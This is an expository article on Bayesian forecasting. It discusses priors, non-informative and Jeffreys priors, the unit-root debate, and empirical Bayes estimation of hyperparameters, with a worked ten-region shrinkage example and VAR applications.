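# Empirical Bayes, non-informative priors and double counting in forecasting models

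## How a prior enters a forecast

Bayesian forecasting assigns a probability distribution to everything the forecaster does not know, including the future value. The forecaster starts with a distribution for the unknowns in a model (the prior), revises it using a sample, and derives the forecast from the revised distribution. Economists forecast growth, asset prices and electricity demand this way, and closely related methods are used to rank schools and hospitals.

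The shape of a prior depends on a few settings, such as how far apart the unknowns are likely to lie, and often nobody knows good values for them in advance. Empirical Bayes estimates these settings from the same sample that the forecaster then analyses. This often works well, but it can look like double counting, because the same observations first build the prior and then update it. Counting evidence twice makes forecast intervals too narrow. How far that worry is justified for empirical Bayes depends on technical details.

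### Prior, likelihood, posterior

A parameter is an unknown number inside a model, for instance the rate at which a region's economy really grows once measurement error is out of the way. Write θ for the parameters and y for the sample. The likelihood, p(y | θ), is the probability density of the observed sample for each value that θ might have. The prior, p(θ), is the distribution that the analyst gives θ before taking the sample into account. It may express personal belief, expert opinion, historical information or deliberate vagueness, as Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, point out. Bayes' theorem combines prior and likelihood into the posterior, the distribution of θ once the sample is in:

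p(θ | y) = p(y | θ) p(θ) / p(y)

The denominator, p(y), is the density of the sample with θ averaged out over the prior. It does not depend on θ, so it only rescales the curve to have area one. Efron (2010), in *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, calls it the hardest part of the formula to calculate and usually the least necessary. But p(y) becomes essential when someone uses the data to choose the prior. In the numerator, the sample appears exactly once, in the likelihood, because the prior p(θ) does not contain y.

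### Hyperparameters and the three-level model

A prior usually belongs to a family of distributions, such as the normal distributions, and one or two numbers, called hyperparameters, specify which member of the family it is. *Prior Selection for Vector Autoregressions* (Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri, 2012) defines hyperparameters as coefficients that shape the prior but do not directly affect the likelihood.

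Vector autoregressions (VARs), the models Giannone and colleagues study, show why hyperparameters matter to forecasters. In a VAR, each of several series depends on past values of all of them, so the model has many coefficients. With seven series and four lags, every equation has 29. Estimating that many coefficients makes both the estimates and the forecasts imprecise. Forecasters therefore add a prior that pulls the coefficients towards a simple benchmark, and a hyperparameter sets how strongly it pulls. If the prior is very tight, the forecasts stay close to what the benchmark implies, which is bad unless the benchmark is nearly right. If it is very loose, the coefficients remain so uncertain that the forecasts vary widely. Giannone and colleagues conclude that neither extreme is likely to forecast well, so someone has to choose a value in between.

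An analyst who is unsure about a hyperparameter can give it a distribution too, and that distribution is a hyperprior. With γ for the hyperparameters, the full model has three levels:

1. Data given parameters: p(y | θ)
2. Parameters given hyperparameters: p(θ | γ)
3. Hyperparameters given a hyperprior: p(γ)

Giannone and colleagues call the distinction between parameters and hyperparameters mostly fictitious, a matter of convenience. In probability theory, γ is just another unknown. An analyst who fixes γ at a single number removes the third level, which is fine if that number is known.

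### What a forecast has to allow for

A posterior describes parameters, and nobody ever observes a parameter. What the forecaster wants is the predictive distribution, the distribution of a future observation ỹ given the sample. Karlsson (2012), in *Forecasting with Bayesian Vector Autoregressions*, calls it the fundamental object in Bayesian forecasting. When the future observation depends on the past only through θ, it is

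p(ỹ | y) = ∫ p(ỹ | θ) p(θ | y) dθ

So the forecaster works out the forecast that would be right for each value of θ, then averages those forecasts, weighting each by the posterior probability of its θ. The variance of the average splits into two parts:

Var(ỹ | y) = E[Var(ỹ | θ) | y] + Var(E[ỹ | θ] | y)

The first term is observation noise, the scatter that would remain if θ were known exactly. The second is the remaining uncertainty about θ.

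More data shrink only the second term. Sosa and colleagues work through the case of n observations with noise variance 1 around a single unknown mean. If the prior for that mean also has variance 1, the forecast variance is 1 + 1/(n + 1), which is 1.5 after one observation, 1.1 after nine and 1.01 after 99, and never falls below 1. It is easy to leave out the second term by mistake, because forecasting from the single best estimate of θ omits it. Lancaster University's *Week 3* lecture notes on Bayesian prediction give the calculation for Poisson counts. With a very vague prior and n past counts, the variance that a forecast from a single estimate omits is 1/n of the variance it includes, so with ten past counts the forecast variance is about 9% too small.

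For most realistic models nobody can do the integral on paper, and forecasters turn to simulation. Karlsson's recipe goes like this:

1. Draw a value of θ from the posterior.
2. Draw a future observation from the model, using that value of θ.
3. Keep the future observation and discard θ.
4. Repeat many times.

Discarding θ averages the forecast over its possible values. Each future observation came from a different θ, so the spread of the collection reflects both the noise and the uncertainty about θ. With 10,000 draws sorted by size, the 250th and the 9,750th mark the ends of a 95% interval. For a forecast several periods ahead, the forecaster repeats step 2, drawing next period's value, feeding it back into the model as if it had happened, and then drawing the one after. Step 1 is often the hard part, and the usual tool for it is Markov chain Monte Carlo, an algorithm that moves from one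 parameter value to another so that, in the long run, it visits each region of values in proportion to its posterior probability. Karlsson warns that careless use of it can give completely misleading results.

Martin, Frazier and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Forecasting in Economics and Finance*, note that the predictive density summarizes uncertainty about the future conditional on the assumed model and the prior. If the forecaster has fixed γ, no amount of simulating θ will account for uncertainty about γ. Including that uncertainty requires an extra step, drawing γ before step 1.

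The standard check on an interval is its coverage, the share of cases in which it contains the true value. A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of cases, though the choice of cases matters a good deal.

### Ten regions

Suppose a statistical office measures growth in ten regions and reports each region's deviation from a known norm, in units where the measurement noise has variance 1. The reported deviation is 3 for region 1, plus or minus 1 for six other regions, and 0 for the remaining three, so the squares sum to 15. The task is to forecast region 1's next measured deviation, assuming that its true deviation stays the same and the next measurement has new noise.

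The model for region i is

yᵢ = θᵢ + noise, with noise ~ N(0, 1)

θᵢ ~ N(0, τ²)

where N(0, τ²) is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ², and all the draws are independent. The true deviations θᵢ are the parameters. The prior mean is 0 because the norm is known. The one hyperparameter is τ², which says how much regions truly differ, and a hyperprior on τ² would supply the third level.

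The set-up is artificial, but *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models* (Morris and Lysy, 2012) uses nearly the same one for ten New York hospitals, with an index of how well patients did after heart bypass surgery. The statewide average is near 0, the noise variance is about 1, and the hospitals' scores range from −2.15 to 2.05.

Now take τ² as known. To get the posterior for region 1, multiply the likelihood by the prior. Both are normal, so the exponent of the product is −½ times

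(y₁ − θ₁)² + θ₁²/τ²

The terms that involve θ₁ are (1 + 1/τ²)θ₁² − 2y₁θ₁. They belong to a normal distribution with variance 1/(1 + 1/τ²) and with a mean equal to y₁ times that variance. It is tidier to write

B = 1/(1 + τ²)

because 1/(1 + 1/τ²) is then just 1 − B, and the posterior is

θ₁ | y₁, τ² ~ N((1 − B)y₁, 1 − B)

(The B in Efron's chapter is 1 − B here.) The next measurement adds noise of variance 1, so the forecast has the same mean, (1 − B)y₁, and variance 2 − B.

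B is the share of the observed deviation that shrinkage removes. If τ² = 1, true differences and noise have the same variance, B is ½, and the forecast for region 1 is 1.5 instead of 3. This reduction makes sense because region 1 has the highest of ten noisy figures, which probably includes some upward noise. Morris and Lysy explain, using the hospital at 2.05, that on average the largest of several noisy measurements exceeds the largest of the true values behind them.

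How much to shrink depends on the noise relative to the true spread. *Shrink Responsibly* (Hull and Kolesár, 2026) estimates how much individual schools in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, raise test scores. The average standard error is 43% of the standard deviation of the estimates for elementary schools and 23% for middle schools, so shrinkage matters more for the elementary schools. The paper also points out that the textbook model gives every unit the same prior, however precisely it is measured. This assumption fails if, say, better schools attract more pupils and so have more precise estimates. The problem doesn't arise for the ten regions here, because they all have the same noise.

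Another objection, harder to avoid, is that the ten regions may be all the regions there are, so it is unclear what it means to call their true deviations random draws. Walters (2024), in *Empirical Bayes Methods in Labor Economics*, raises this about the schools of a single city and answers that the random-draw model need not be literally true. Shrinkage towards a common centre can reduce the total squared error across units even if the true values are a fixed list of numbers. This is a good answer for point forecasts but not for intervals. Morris and Lysy note that no method gives each unit an interval that is shorter on average than the unshrunken one and still has the promised coverage for every possible list of true values. Shorter intervals therefore have to rely on the second level of the model.

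In the example, with τ² = 1, the 95% forecast interval for region 1 is 1.5 ± 2.40. Over many regions whose true deviations come from N(0, 1), intervals built this way contain the next measurement 95% of the time. Coverage is also 95% among regions whose measurement was 3, so singling out the highest region after seeing the data does not lower the coverage. But coverage is about 97% for a region whose true deviation is 0 and about 79% for one whose true deviation is 3. The 95% is an average over the prior, and it is correct only if τ² is correct.

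### Who supplies τ²

With τ² known, the other nine regions are useless for forecasting region 1. Their measurements appear nowhere in the formulas. What they can do is show how widely regions differ, and this is worth knowing, because the forecast for region 1 changes a lot with τ²:

| τ² | B | Forecast mean | Forecast variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1.96 to 1.96 |
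| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 | −1.55 to 2.75 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.90 to 3.90 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 | −0.23 to 5.03 |
| no limit | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0.23 to 5.77 |

The centre of the forecast moves by 1.8 between the second row and the fourth, while the interval gets only about a fifth wider. The main harm from a wrong τ² is therefore that the interval is in the wrong place.

The forecaster must decide how to handle τ². A forecaster who wants to add nothing to the data can use a non-informative prior, in the simplest case a flat one on each θᵢ, which leads to the last row of the table. In empirical Bayes, the forecaster estimates τ² from the ten deviations and puts the estimate into the formulas as though it were known. In hierarchical Bayes, the forecaster gives τ² a hyperprior and averages the forecast over the values of τ² that remain plausible after seeing the sample.

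## What a non-informative prior assumes

A forecaster with no opinion about a parameter still needs a prior to use Bayes' theorem. Formal rules supply non-informative priors automatically. But a prior with almost no information about one quantity can carry a lot about another, and sometimes the forecast depends on the second quantity.

### Flat priors and the choice of scale

A flat prior gives every value of the parameter the same density, p(θ) ∝ 1, where ∝ means "is proportional to". It is based on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should treat values alike unless we have a reason to favour one over another. The posterior is then the likelihood, rescaled to have area one.

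But analysts can usually write the same parameter in several ways, and indifference on one scale is an opinion on another. Take a first-order autoregression,

yₜ = ρyₜ₋₁ + uₜ

in which each quarter's value is ρ times the last one plus a new shock u. After four quarters, a share a = ρ⁴ of any shock remains. If a forecaster puts a flat prior on ρ between 0 and 1, the change-of-variable rule gives the density of a:

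p(a) = p(ρ) |dρ/da| = ¼ a^(−3/4)

A flat prior between 0 and 1 on the quarterly coefficient ρ implies a prior on the annual coefficient a = ρ⁴ that is far from flat, with most of its weight near zero. The forecaster has assigned a probability of 84% to less than half of a shock surviving the year, because ρ⁴ is below 0.5 whenever ρ is below 0.84. A colleague who works with annual data and puts a flat prior on a assigns 50% to the same event. Leamer (1991), in *Comment on 'To Criticize the Critics'*, objects to forming any prior about ρ before knowing what the series is and how long a period lasts. His own beliefs about ρ would depend on whether a period was a century or a second, and on whether the series was real wages or the Dow Jones average.

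### Jeffreys and reference priors

Harold Jeffreys found a rule that gives the same answer on every scale. It uses the Fisher information, which measures how sharply a typical sample would pin down θ:

I(θ) = −E[d² log p(y | θ)/dθ²]

The expectation runs over the samples that the model would generate at that θ. The Jeffreys prior is proportional to √I(θ).

For a count y with a Poisson distribution and rate λ, the derivation takes three lines:

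log p(y | λ) = y log λ − λ − log y!

d² log p(y | λ)/dλ² = −y/λ²

I(λ) = E[y]/λ² = 1/λ

For a Poisson rate λ, the Jeffreys prior is proportional to λ^(−1/2). In general, it is proportional to √I(θ), where I is the Fisher information, and it gives the same distribution whichever scale the analyst uses. If φ is θ on another scale, the chain rule gives I(φ) = I(θ)(dθ/dφ)², so √I(φ) = √I(θ) |dθ/dφ|. A density changes by the same factor, |dθ/dφ|, when the analyst switches from θ to φ. For a normal mean with known noise variance, the information is the same everywhere, so the Jeffreys prior is flat.

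Leamer is unimpressed by the Jeffreys rule, which he regards as a convention for analysts who don't talk to each other. Two analysts who use different scales could also reach the same posterior by agreeing on equivalent priors.

Averaging over samples that never occurred also has a drawback, which is that the prior can depend on when the experimenter planned to stop. Stock (1991), in *Bayesian Approaches to the 'Unit Root' Problem*, discusses a standard example in which two experimenters each observe four successes and six failures. One planned ten trials, and the other planned to stop at the fourth success. Their likelihoods are proportional as functions of the success probability π, but the Jeffreys prior is π^(−1/2)(1 − π)^(−1/2) for the fixed number of trials and π^(−1)(1 − π)^(−1/2) for the stopping rule. The posterior means are 0.41 and 0.38. Stock thinks the plan is part of the evidence.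 Anyone who holds the likelihood principle, that data should affect conclusions only through the likelihood, has to reject the Jeffreys rule here.

A reference prior is the prior that maximizes the expected change from prior to posterior as the experiment is repeated without limit. In regular models with one parameter, this is the Jeffreys prior. With several parameters, the reference prior can depend on which one the analyst cares about most. *The Formal Definition of Reference Priors* (Berger, Bernardo and Sun, 2009) gives a rigorous general definition.

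They also give the main reason to want such a prior, which is that the conclusions depend only on the assumed model and the data. Two statistical offices with the same model and sample will publish the same forecast, and neither can tune the prior to the sample, because the rule fixes the prior without using the outcomes. In small regular models, intervals from these priors also have coverage close to the stated level. With one parameter and n observations, the coverage error of a one-sided Jeffreys interval generally shrinks like 1/n, compared with 1/√n for most other smooth priors.

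### Priors with infinite area

A flat prior over the whole number line has infinite area, so it isn't a probability distribution. Statisticians call such priors improper but still use them, because the posterior is often proper. The posterior is proper when the likelihood times the prior has a finite area for the observed sample.

The Poisson case shows how this can fail. Suppose that n periods produce S events. Under the Jeffreys prior, the posterior is proportional to λ^(S − 1/2) e^(−nλ), which has a finite area for every S, even zero. Under a flat prior on log λ, which is 1/λ on the scale of λ, the posterior is proportional to λ^(S − 1) e^(−nλ). If S = 0, the area near λ = 0 is infinite, so there is no posterior. A simulation may still produce draws that look normal.

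Even when the posterior is proper, an improper prior makes the size of the marginal likelihood, p(y), meaningless on its own. Multiplying the prior by ten multiplies p(y) by ten but leaves the posterior unchanged.

### The ten regions under a flat prior

With a flat prior on each true deviation, the posterior for region 1 is N(3, 1). The forecast has mean 3, variance 2 and a 95% interval of 3 ± 2.77, as in the last row of the earlier table. The joint posterior for all ten regions is a product of ten separate densities, so measurements from the other nine regions don't affect this forecast.

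Unlike shrinkage intervals, the flat-prior interval has exactly 95% coverage whatever a region's true deviation, because the next measurement minus the current one is a difference of two noise terms. This coverage does not depend on a value for τ². It does not hold, however, among regions selected for their high scores. If true deviations come from N(0, 1), the interval contains the next measurement for only about 85% of the regions measured at 3, and nearly all the misses fall below it.

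A prior that is flat in each deviation also puts nearly all its weight on large differences between regions. The volume of a ten-dimensional ball grows with the tenth power of its radius, so doubling the radius multiplies the prior weight inside by 1,024. In the posterior, the expected value of θᵢ² is yᵢ² + 1. The measured squared deviations sum to 15, so the expected sum of the true ones is 15 + 10 = 25. But measurement noise adds 10 to the sum on average, so a measured sum of 15 suggests a true sum of about 5.

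This matters for point estimates. An estimator is inadmissible if some other estimator's expected error is never larger, whatever the true values, and is smaller for some of them. Charles Stein proved in 1956 that the raw measurements are inadmissible as estimates of three or more normal means under summed squared error. He later published an explicit improvement with Willard James, which multiplies every measurement by 1 − a/S, where S is now the sum of the squared measurements and a is a constant.

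The proof rests on an identity for normal noise of variance 1, which comes from integration by parts: E[(yᵢ − θᵢ)g(y)] = E[∂g/∂yᵢ]. Setting g = yᵢ/S and adding over k means gives (k − 2)E[1/S], and the expected total squared error of the shrunken estimates is

k − 2a(k − 2)E[1/S] + a²E[1/S]

The raw measurements have an expected total error of k. Any a between 0 and 2(k − 2) gives a lower error, and such an a exists only if k is at least three. The best choice, a = k − 2, cuts the expected total error from 10 to 2 for ten regions whose true deviations are all zero. The gain shrinks as the true deviations grow, but the expected total error always stays below k.

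Stein's result concerns the total error across regions and doesn't guarantee a better estimate for region 1 alone. Shrinkage can worsen the estimate for a region that truly differs from the rest. With a single mean, the raw measurement is admissible. But for anyone forecasting all ten regions under this loss, using the flat prior reduces accuracy without any compensating benefit.

### Flat priors in a VAR

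A VAR has many more than ten parameters. With n variables and p lags, each equation has np + 1 coefficients, counting the constant, so the system has n(np + 1). Sims and Zha (1998), in *Bayesian methods for dynamic multivariate models*, take six variables and four lags as realistic for a small quarterly model, which therefore has 150 coefficients. A model with twenty variables and six lags has 2,420. Forty years of quarterly data give only 160 observations of each series.

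Under a flat prior, the Bayesian analysis of all these coefficients reproduces ordinary least squares, the method that picks the coefficients with the smallest sum of squared errors. For one equation, let y hold the values to explain, X the lagged values and a column of ones, β the coefficients and σ² the variance of the shocks. The exponent of the likelihood is −1/(2σ²) times

(y − Xβ)′(y − Xβ) = (y − Xβ̂)′(y − Xβ̂) + (β − β̂)′X′X(β − β̂)

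where β̂ is the least-squares estimate. Only the last term involves β, and a flat prior adds nothing to it, so the posterior given σ² is

β | σ², y ~ N(β̂, σ²(X′X)⁻¹)

Under a non-informative prior, the posterior has the same centre and spread as least squares. Every equation in a VAR has the same regressors, X, so the result carries over to the full system.

A forecaster who uses a flat prior therefore gets the same imprecision as least squares with many coefficients. Giannone and colleagues also cite Stein's result against flat priors in VARs. Sims and Zha suspect that sampling error under flat priors kept one branch of the literature to models of six to eight variables.

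### A path fixed by the starting values

Christopher Sims identified a more specific fault. The derivation above takes the first p observations as given and models only what follows. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2017), in *Priors for the Long Run*, set out the consequences, starting with the autoregression

yₜ = c + ρyₜ₋₁ + uₜ

Substituting backwards to the first observation splits the series into a sum of past shocks and a part that contains no shocks. If ρ is not 1, the part without shocks is

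μ + ρᵗ⁻¹(y₁ − μ), with μ = c/(1 − ρ)

If the coefficients are known, the model's forecast on the first day is a smooth path from the starting value to the long-run mean μ. Sims objects that flat-prior estimates attribute far too much of a series' history to this path.

Part of the reason is that the usual likelihood takes y₁ as given, so it doesn't penalize a mean far from y₁. Suppose y₁ = 0, c = 0.5, ρ = 0.95 and the shocks have variance 1. Then μ = 10, and the path climbs from 0 to 8.7 over the next forty periods. A series that had followed this model for a long time would have a standard deviation of 3.2 around its mean, so a start at 0 would be very unusual. Including the density of y₁ in the likelihood would make these coefficients about 130 times less likely than if the series had started at its mean.

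The flat prior also contributes, again through the change of variable. Because c = (1 − ρ)μ, a prior that is flat in c and ρ has density proportional to |1 − ρ| in terms of μ and ρ. This density is ten times as high at ρ = 0.9 as at ρ = 0.99, and zero at ρ = 1, where the path would be a straight line. A flat prior on μ and ρ has the opposite effect and puts too much posterior weight near ρ = 1. As ρ approaches 1, the data contain less information about μ, and averaging over μ leaves a factor of 1/|1 − ρ|, whose integral near ρ = 1 is infinite. Schotman and Van Dijk (1991) showed that the posterior for ρ is then improper, and traced this to the fact that a random walk with no constant (ρ = 1) has no mean.

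Sims demonstrated the problem on simulated random walks, where all the movement comes from shocks. The fitted models still attributed much of the slow movement to the path. Giannone and colleagues prove that, for a random walk without drift, the share of the variation assigned to the path does not shrink to zero even as the sample grows.

In a VAR with n series and p lags, the path is a combination of np exponential curves and a constant, so it can bend in many more ways. Sims and Zha point out that six series with five lags can exactly fit polynomials in time of order 29. They call the argument heuristic, since fitting polynomials is not the same as fitting economic data, but actual VARs do behave this way. Giannone and colleagues fitted seven US series with five lags to quarterly data for 1955 to 1994. The flat-prior estimates imply that most of the long rise and fall in interest rates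 was predictable in 1955, as were the extremely low rates around 2010. It would be odd to think a forecaster in 1955 could have predicted these movements, whatever coefficients they had.

Priors centred on random walks do not necessarily help either. The popular Minnesota prior, at its conventional tightness, produces paths much like those from a flat prior.

### The unit-root dispute

When ρ = 1, a series has a unit root, which means that shocks never fade and the series has no mean to return to. When ρ is below 1, shocks die out, and when it is above 1, they grow without limit. Long-range forecasts differ greatly between these cases, and in 1991 econometricians argued at length over which prior is neutral among them.

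Sims and Uhlig (1991), in *Understanding Unit Rooters*, simulated many series with values of ρ spread evenly over a range and plotted each true ρ against its least-squares estimate. When the true value is fixed near 1, the estimates are skewed and on average too low, so a classical statistician adjusts them upwards. A Bayesian with a flat prior makes no adjustment, because the true values behind any given estimate lie symmetrically around it. The two approaches agree in large samples in most problems, but not in this one. Sims and Uhlig concluded that no single prior justifies reading the p-values of classical tests as probabilities.

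Phillips, in *To Criticize the Critics*, replied that the flat prior is informative here and proposed the Jeffreys prior instead. The Jeffreys prior is proportional to the square root of the information about ρ, which is the expected sum of squared past values divided by the shock variance. This sum grows quickly with ρ because persistent series move far from their starting values. For 100 observations of a series that starts at zero, the Jeffreys prior is 2.2 times as high at ρ = 0.9 as at ρ = 0, 7 times as high at ρ = 1 and about 130 times as high at ρ = 1.05. With this prior, Phillips found much weaker evidence against unit roots than the flat-prior studies had.

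The best evidence for Phillips's side is the poor coverage of flat-prior intervals. Stock simulated series of 100 observations with a true unit root and fitted a constant and a time trend as well as ρ. The flat-prior 95% intervals contained the true value only 39% of the time. This is a severe failure for a supposedly neutral prior, although Bayesians can reply that they never promised coverage at one fixed value of ρ. But Stock also reports that when the true ρ was 0.5, Kim and Maddala found that the Jeffreys prior gave estimates substantially biased towards 1, while the flat prior gave little bias. Stock also asks why anyone who judges priors by classical standards should not use classical methods instead.

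Leamer denied that either prior expresses ignorance. For the US savings rate, he expected ρ to be close to 1 but almost certainly below it. The flat prior does not favour values near 1, and the Jeffreys prior heavily favours values above 1. He was also disturbed that the Jeffreys prior depends on the sample size. With T observations, the ratio of its height at ρ = 1 to its height at ρ = 0 is √(T/2), which rises from 5 to about 7 when the sample grows from 50 to 100. He held that ignorance means having a range of acceptable priors, and that an honest analyst reports how the conclusions vary across that range.

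Sims (1991), in *Comment on 'To Criticize the Critics,' by Peter C. B. Phillips*, answered that his main point with Uhlig had been what the likelihood principle implies for unit roots, not the choice of prior. He said Phillips had dealt with that point only indirectly.

Some of the disagreement between classical and flat-prior Bayesian results comes from how each treats the first observation. In *Contrasting Bayesian and Frequentist Approaches to Autoregressions*, Jarociński and Marcet (2014) point out that classical studies usually draw it from the long-run distribution of the series, while flat-prior Bayesians take it as given. They repeated Sims and Uhlig's simulation with an unknown constant, 100 observations and the same treatment of the first observation on both sides. If the distribution of that observation depends on the parameters, a flat-prior Bayesian who sees an estimate of 0.95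 puts the true ρ at about 0.97, adjusting upwards as a classical statistician would, and if it doesn't, neither adjusts. The two approaches still differ when the constant is known, as in Sims and Uhlig's study, but applied forecasters rarely know it.

The model of the first observation matters as much as the prior, and it is not easy to specify. Giannone and colleagues point out that most macroeconomic series are close to having a unit root, where the long-run distribution barely exists or does not exist. They prefer an openly informative prior that penalizes paths that explain too much of the data.

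The prior's treatment of explosive values (ρ above 1) matters most for forecasts. Uhlig (1994), in *What Macroeconomists Should Know about Unit Roots*, describes a consensus distaste for such values and warns that the tails of the predictive distribution can be sensitive to how the prior handles them. With ρ = 1.05 in quarterly data, a deviation grows sevenfold in ten years, so even a small posterior probability that ρ exceeds 1 can greatly widen a ten-year forecast interval.

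## How empirical Bayes chooses the prior

Empirical Bayes uses all ten measurements to estimate τ², so the other nine regions affect the forecast for region 1. They would have no effect under a flat prior.

### Learning a prior from similar cases

The name comes from Herbert Robbins, whose *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistics* (1956) considered a statistician who meets the same kind of problem repeatedly. Each case has its own parameter, and all the parameters come from one distribution, G. If the statistician knew G, it would be the right prior. Usually G is unknown, and Robbins remarked that formal rules like Jeffreys's do not solve this, since they prescribe a form for G without determining what G is.

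His best-known example is a count x with a Poisson distribution and rate λ. Multiplying the probability of x by λ gives

λ · e^(−λ) λ^x / x! = (x + 1) · e^(−λ) λ^(x+1) / (x + 1)!

Now average both sides over G and divide by p(x), the share of all cases that have the count x. The left side becomes the posterior mean of λ, so

E[λ | x] = (x + 1) p(x + 1) / p(x)

The formula no longer contains G, so the statistician can estimate the posterior mean by counting cases. Suppose that 200 of an insurer's drivers made one claim last year and 60 made two. The estimated claim rate for a driver with one claim is then 2 × 60/200 = 0.6. For any given x, this estimate converges to the true posterior mean as the number of cases grows, whatever G is. The posterior mean can be much more accurate than the raw count. If the rates have a gamma distribution with mean 10 and variance 1, a statistician who knows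 G has an expected squared error one eleventh as large as someone who uses the raw count.

But the method needs many cases. In a small portfolio where one driver made one claim and nobody made two, the formula gives that driver a rate of zero. Morris (1983), in *Parametric Empirical Bayes Inference*, therefore assumes that the prior belongs to a family with a few unknown numbers, such as the normal distributions, and estimates only those numbers. The usual way of estimating them is type II maximum likelihood, which I. J. Good named in the 1960s. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, reviewed the James–Stein estimator in empirical Bayes terms.

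Morris places empirical Bayes between textbook Bayesian analysis, where the family of priors has a single member, and classical analysis, where it contains every prior that puts all its weight on one point. He lists applications of empirical Bayes, including income estimates for small areas from the US census, false-alarm rates at New York fire alarm boxes and law school admissions. In each, shrinkage predicted new data more accurately than the traditional method.

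### The marginal likelihood of τ²

To estimate τ², the forecaster needs the distribution of the measurements with the true deviations averaged out. Each measurement is a true deviation with variance τ² plus noise with variance 1, so

yᵢ ~ N(0, 1 + τ²)

independently across regions. Multiplying the ten densities, with squares that sum to 15 and B = 1/(1 + τ²) as before, gives the marginal likelihood

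p(y | τ²) ∝ B⁵ exp(−7.5B)

Its logarithm is 5 log B − 7.5B, apart from a constant. The slope, 5/B − 7.5, is zero at B = 2/3, which means τ² = 0.5. Subtracting the noise variance, 1, from the average squared measurement, 1.5, gives the same answer. If that average were below 1, the subtraction would give a negative number and the estimate of τ² would be zero.

| τ² | B | 5 log B | −7.5B | Log marginal likelihood | Relative to peak |
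|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −7.50 | −7.50 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | −2.03 | −5.00 | −7.03 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −3.47 | −3.75 | −7.22 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −8.05 | −1.50 | −9.55 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.01 | −23.08 | −0.07 | −23.15 | 0.0000001 |

The column −7.5B measures misfit. It is worst at τ² = 0, where the model has to put all the scatter down to noise, and it almost vanishes when τ² is large. The column 5 log B is the price of a vague prior. A prior that allows for almost any measurement cannot give much density to the ones that actually occurred. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, describe this price as an Occam factor, the width of the posterior divided by the width of the prior. For one region the ratio is exactly √B, and for ten it is B⁵. With τ² = 100, the prior is ten times as wide as the posterior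 in every region, and the marginal likelihood is ten million times lower than at its peak. A forecaster who maximizes it will therefore not end up with a nearly flat prior on data like these. (In a VAR, the marginal likelihood also splits into a term for fit and a penalty.)

On the other side of the peak, the curve is almost level. At τ² = 0, where all regions are identical, the marginal likelihood is 62% of its maximum. The usual 95% range, which includes every value whose log likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum, runs from 0 to about 3.2. Over this range, the forecast for region 1 moves from 0 to 2.3. So data from ten regions are enough to rule out very large differences, but barely enough to distinguish τ² = 0.5 from no differences at all. If τ² were 0.5, the estimate of τ² from ten new measurements would be exactly zero about 24% of the time.

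Empirical Bayes nevertheless uses only the value of τ² at the peak of the marginal likelihood. Putting the corresponding B = 2/3 into the earlier formulas gives the plug-in posterior for region 1, which is N(1, 1/3). The forecast has mean 1 and variance 4/3, so its 95% interval is 1.00 ± 2.26, compared with 3.00 ± 2.77 under the flat prior. The plug-in interval leaves out the uncertainty about τ².

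Few models have a marginal likelihood that can be maximized without simulation. VARs with the usual priors are an exception, since Giannone and colleagues derive their marginal likelihood in closed form. In *Scalable Empirical Bayes Inference and Bayesian Sensitivity Analysis*, Doss and Linero start from an identity for the ratio of two marginal likelihoods. The forecaster draws parameters from the posterior under one hyperparameter value, h₁, and averages the ratio of the prior density under another value, h, to the prior density under h₁. This average estimates the ratio of the marginal likelihood under h to that under h₁. One simulation can in principle estimate this ratio for every h, but the average becomes very unstable when h is far from h₁, because the draws miss the parameter region that matters under h. Doss and Linero instead give h a temporary distribution, let it vary within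 the simulation, and divide that distribution out at the end.

### The James–Stein estimate as a plug-in

The plug-in posterior mean multiplies each measurement by 1 minus the estimate of B. The James–Stein estimator from the previous section multiplies each measurement by 1 − (k − 2)/S, where k is the number of regions and S the sum of squares, so it is an empirical Bayes rule that estimates B by (k − 2)/S, which is 8/15 here. Maximizing the marginal likelihood instead gives the estimate k/S, or 10/15.

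The factor k − 2 makes the estimate of B unbiased. Every measurement has variance 1/B, so SB has a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom, and its reciprocal has mean 1/(k − 2). The average of (k − 2)/S over repeated samples is therefore exactly B, while k/S is too high by a quarter on average when k is ten. Morris attributes the excess to the fact that B is a convex function of τ², so even an unbiased estimate of τ² produces an estimate of B that is too large on average. He computes B from the estimate of τ², with negative estimates set to zero, and multiplies the result by (k − 2)/k. For the ten regions this gives 0.8 × 2/3 = 8/15 again. His estimate can never exceed 0.8 here, so it never treats the regions as identical.

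With B = 8/15, the posterior mean for region 1 is 1.4, and the forecast interval is 1.40 ± 2.37. *Empirical Bayes methods in classical and Bayesian inference* (Petrone, Rizzelli and colleagues, 2014) presents the maximum-likelihood and James–Stein choices as coinciding. They nearly coincide with hundreds of regions, but with ten regions their forecasts differ by 0.4. We cannot tell from the data which choice is better, because the marginal likelihood at 8/15 is 89% of its peak value.

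Choosing B by estimated accuracy, an alternative that Doss and Linero describe, does not help either. For shrinkage by a fixed B, an unbiased estimate of the total squared error is k − 2kB + SB², which is 10 − 20B + 15B² here. This estimate is smallest at B = 2/3, the same value that maximizes the marginal likelihood.

Whichever version the forecaster uses, estimating the prior recovers most of the benefit of knowing it. According to Morris, the expected squared error of the James–Stein estimate for each region is

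1 − ((k − 2)/k) B

compared with 1 for the raw measurement and 1 − B for someone who knows τ². If the true B is 2/3, these errors are 0.47, 1 and 0.33. Ten regions therefore deliver 80% of the possible gain. This holds for every region separately, which is more than Stein's theorem promises, but only as an average over a normal population of true deviations. Morris attributes most of the benefit to assuming such a population in the first place, and less of it to the exact way of estimating B.

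### A product of one-step forecasts

For time series, there is another way to read the marginal likelihood, and it makes the reuse of the sample look much less suspicious. Write "past" for all the observations before yₜ. By the definition of a conditional density,

p(past, yₜ | γ) = p(past | γ) p(yₜ | past, γ)

Applying this to the last observation, then to the one before it, and so on back to the first, gives

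p(y | γ) = p(y₁ | γ) × p(y₂ | y₁, γ) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, γ) × …

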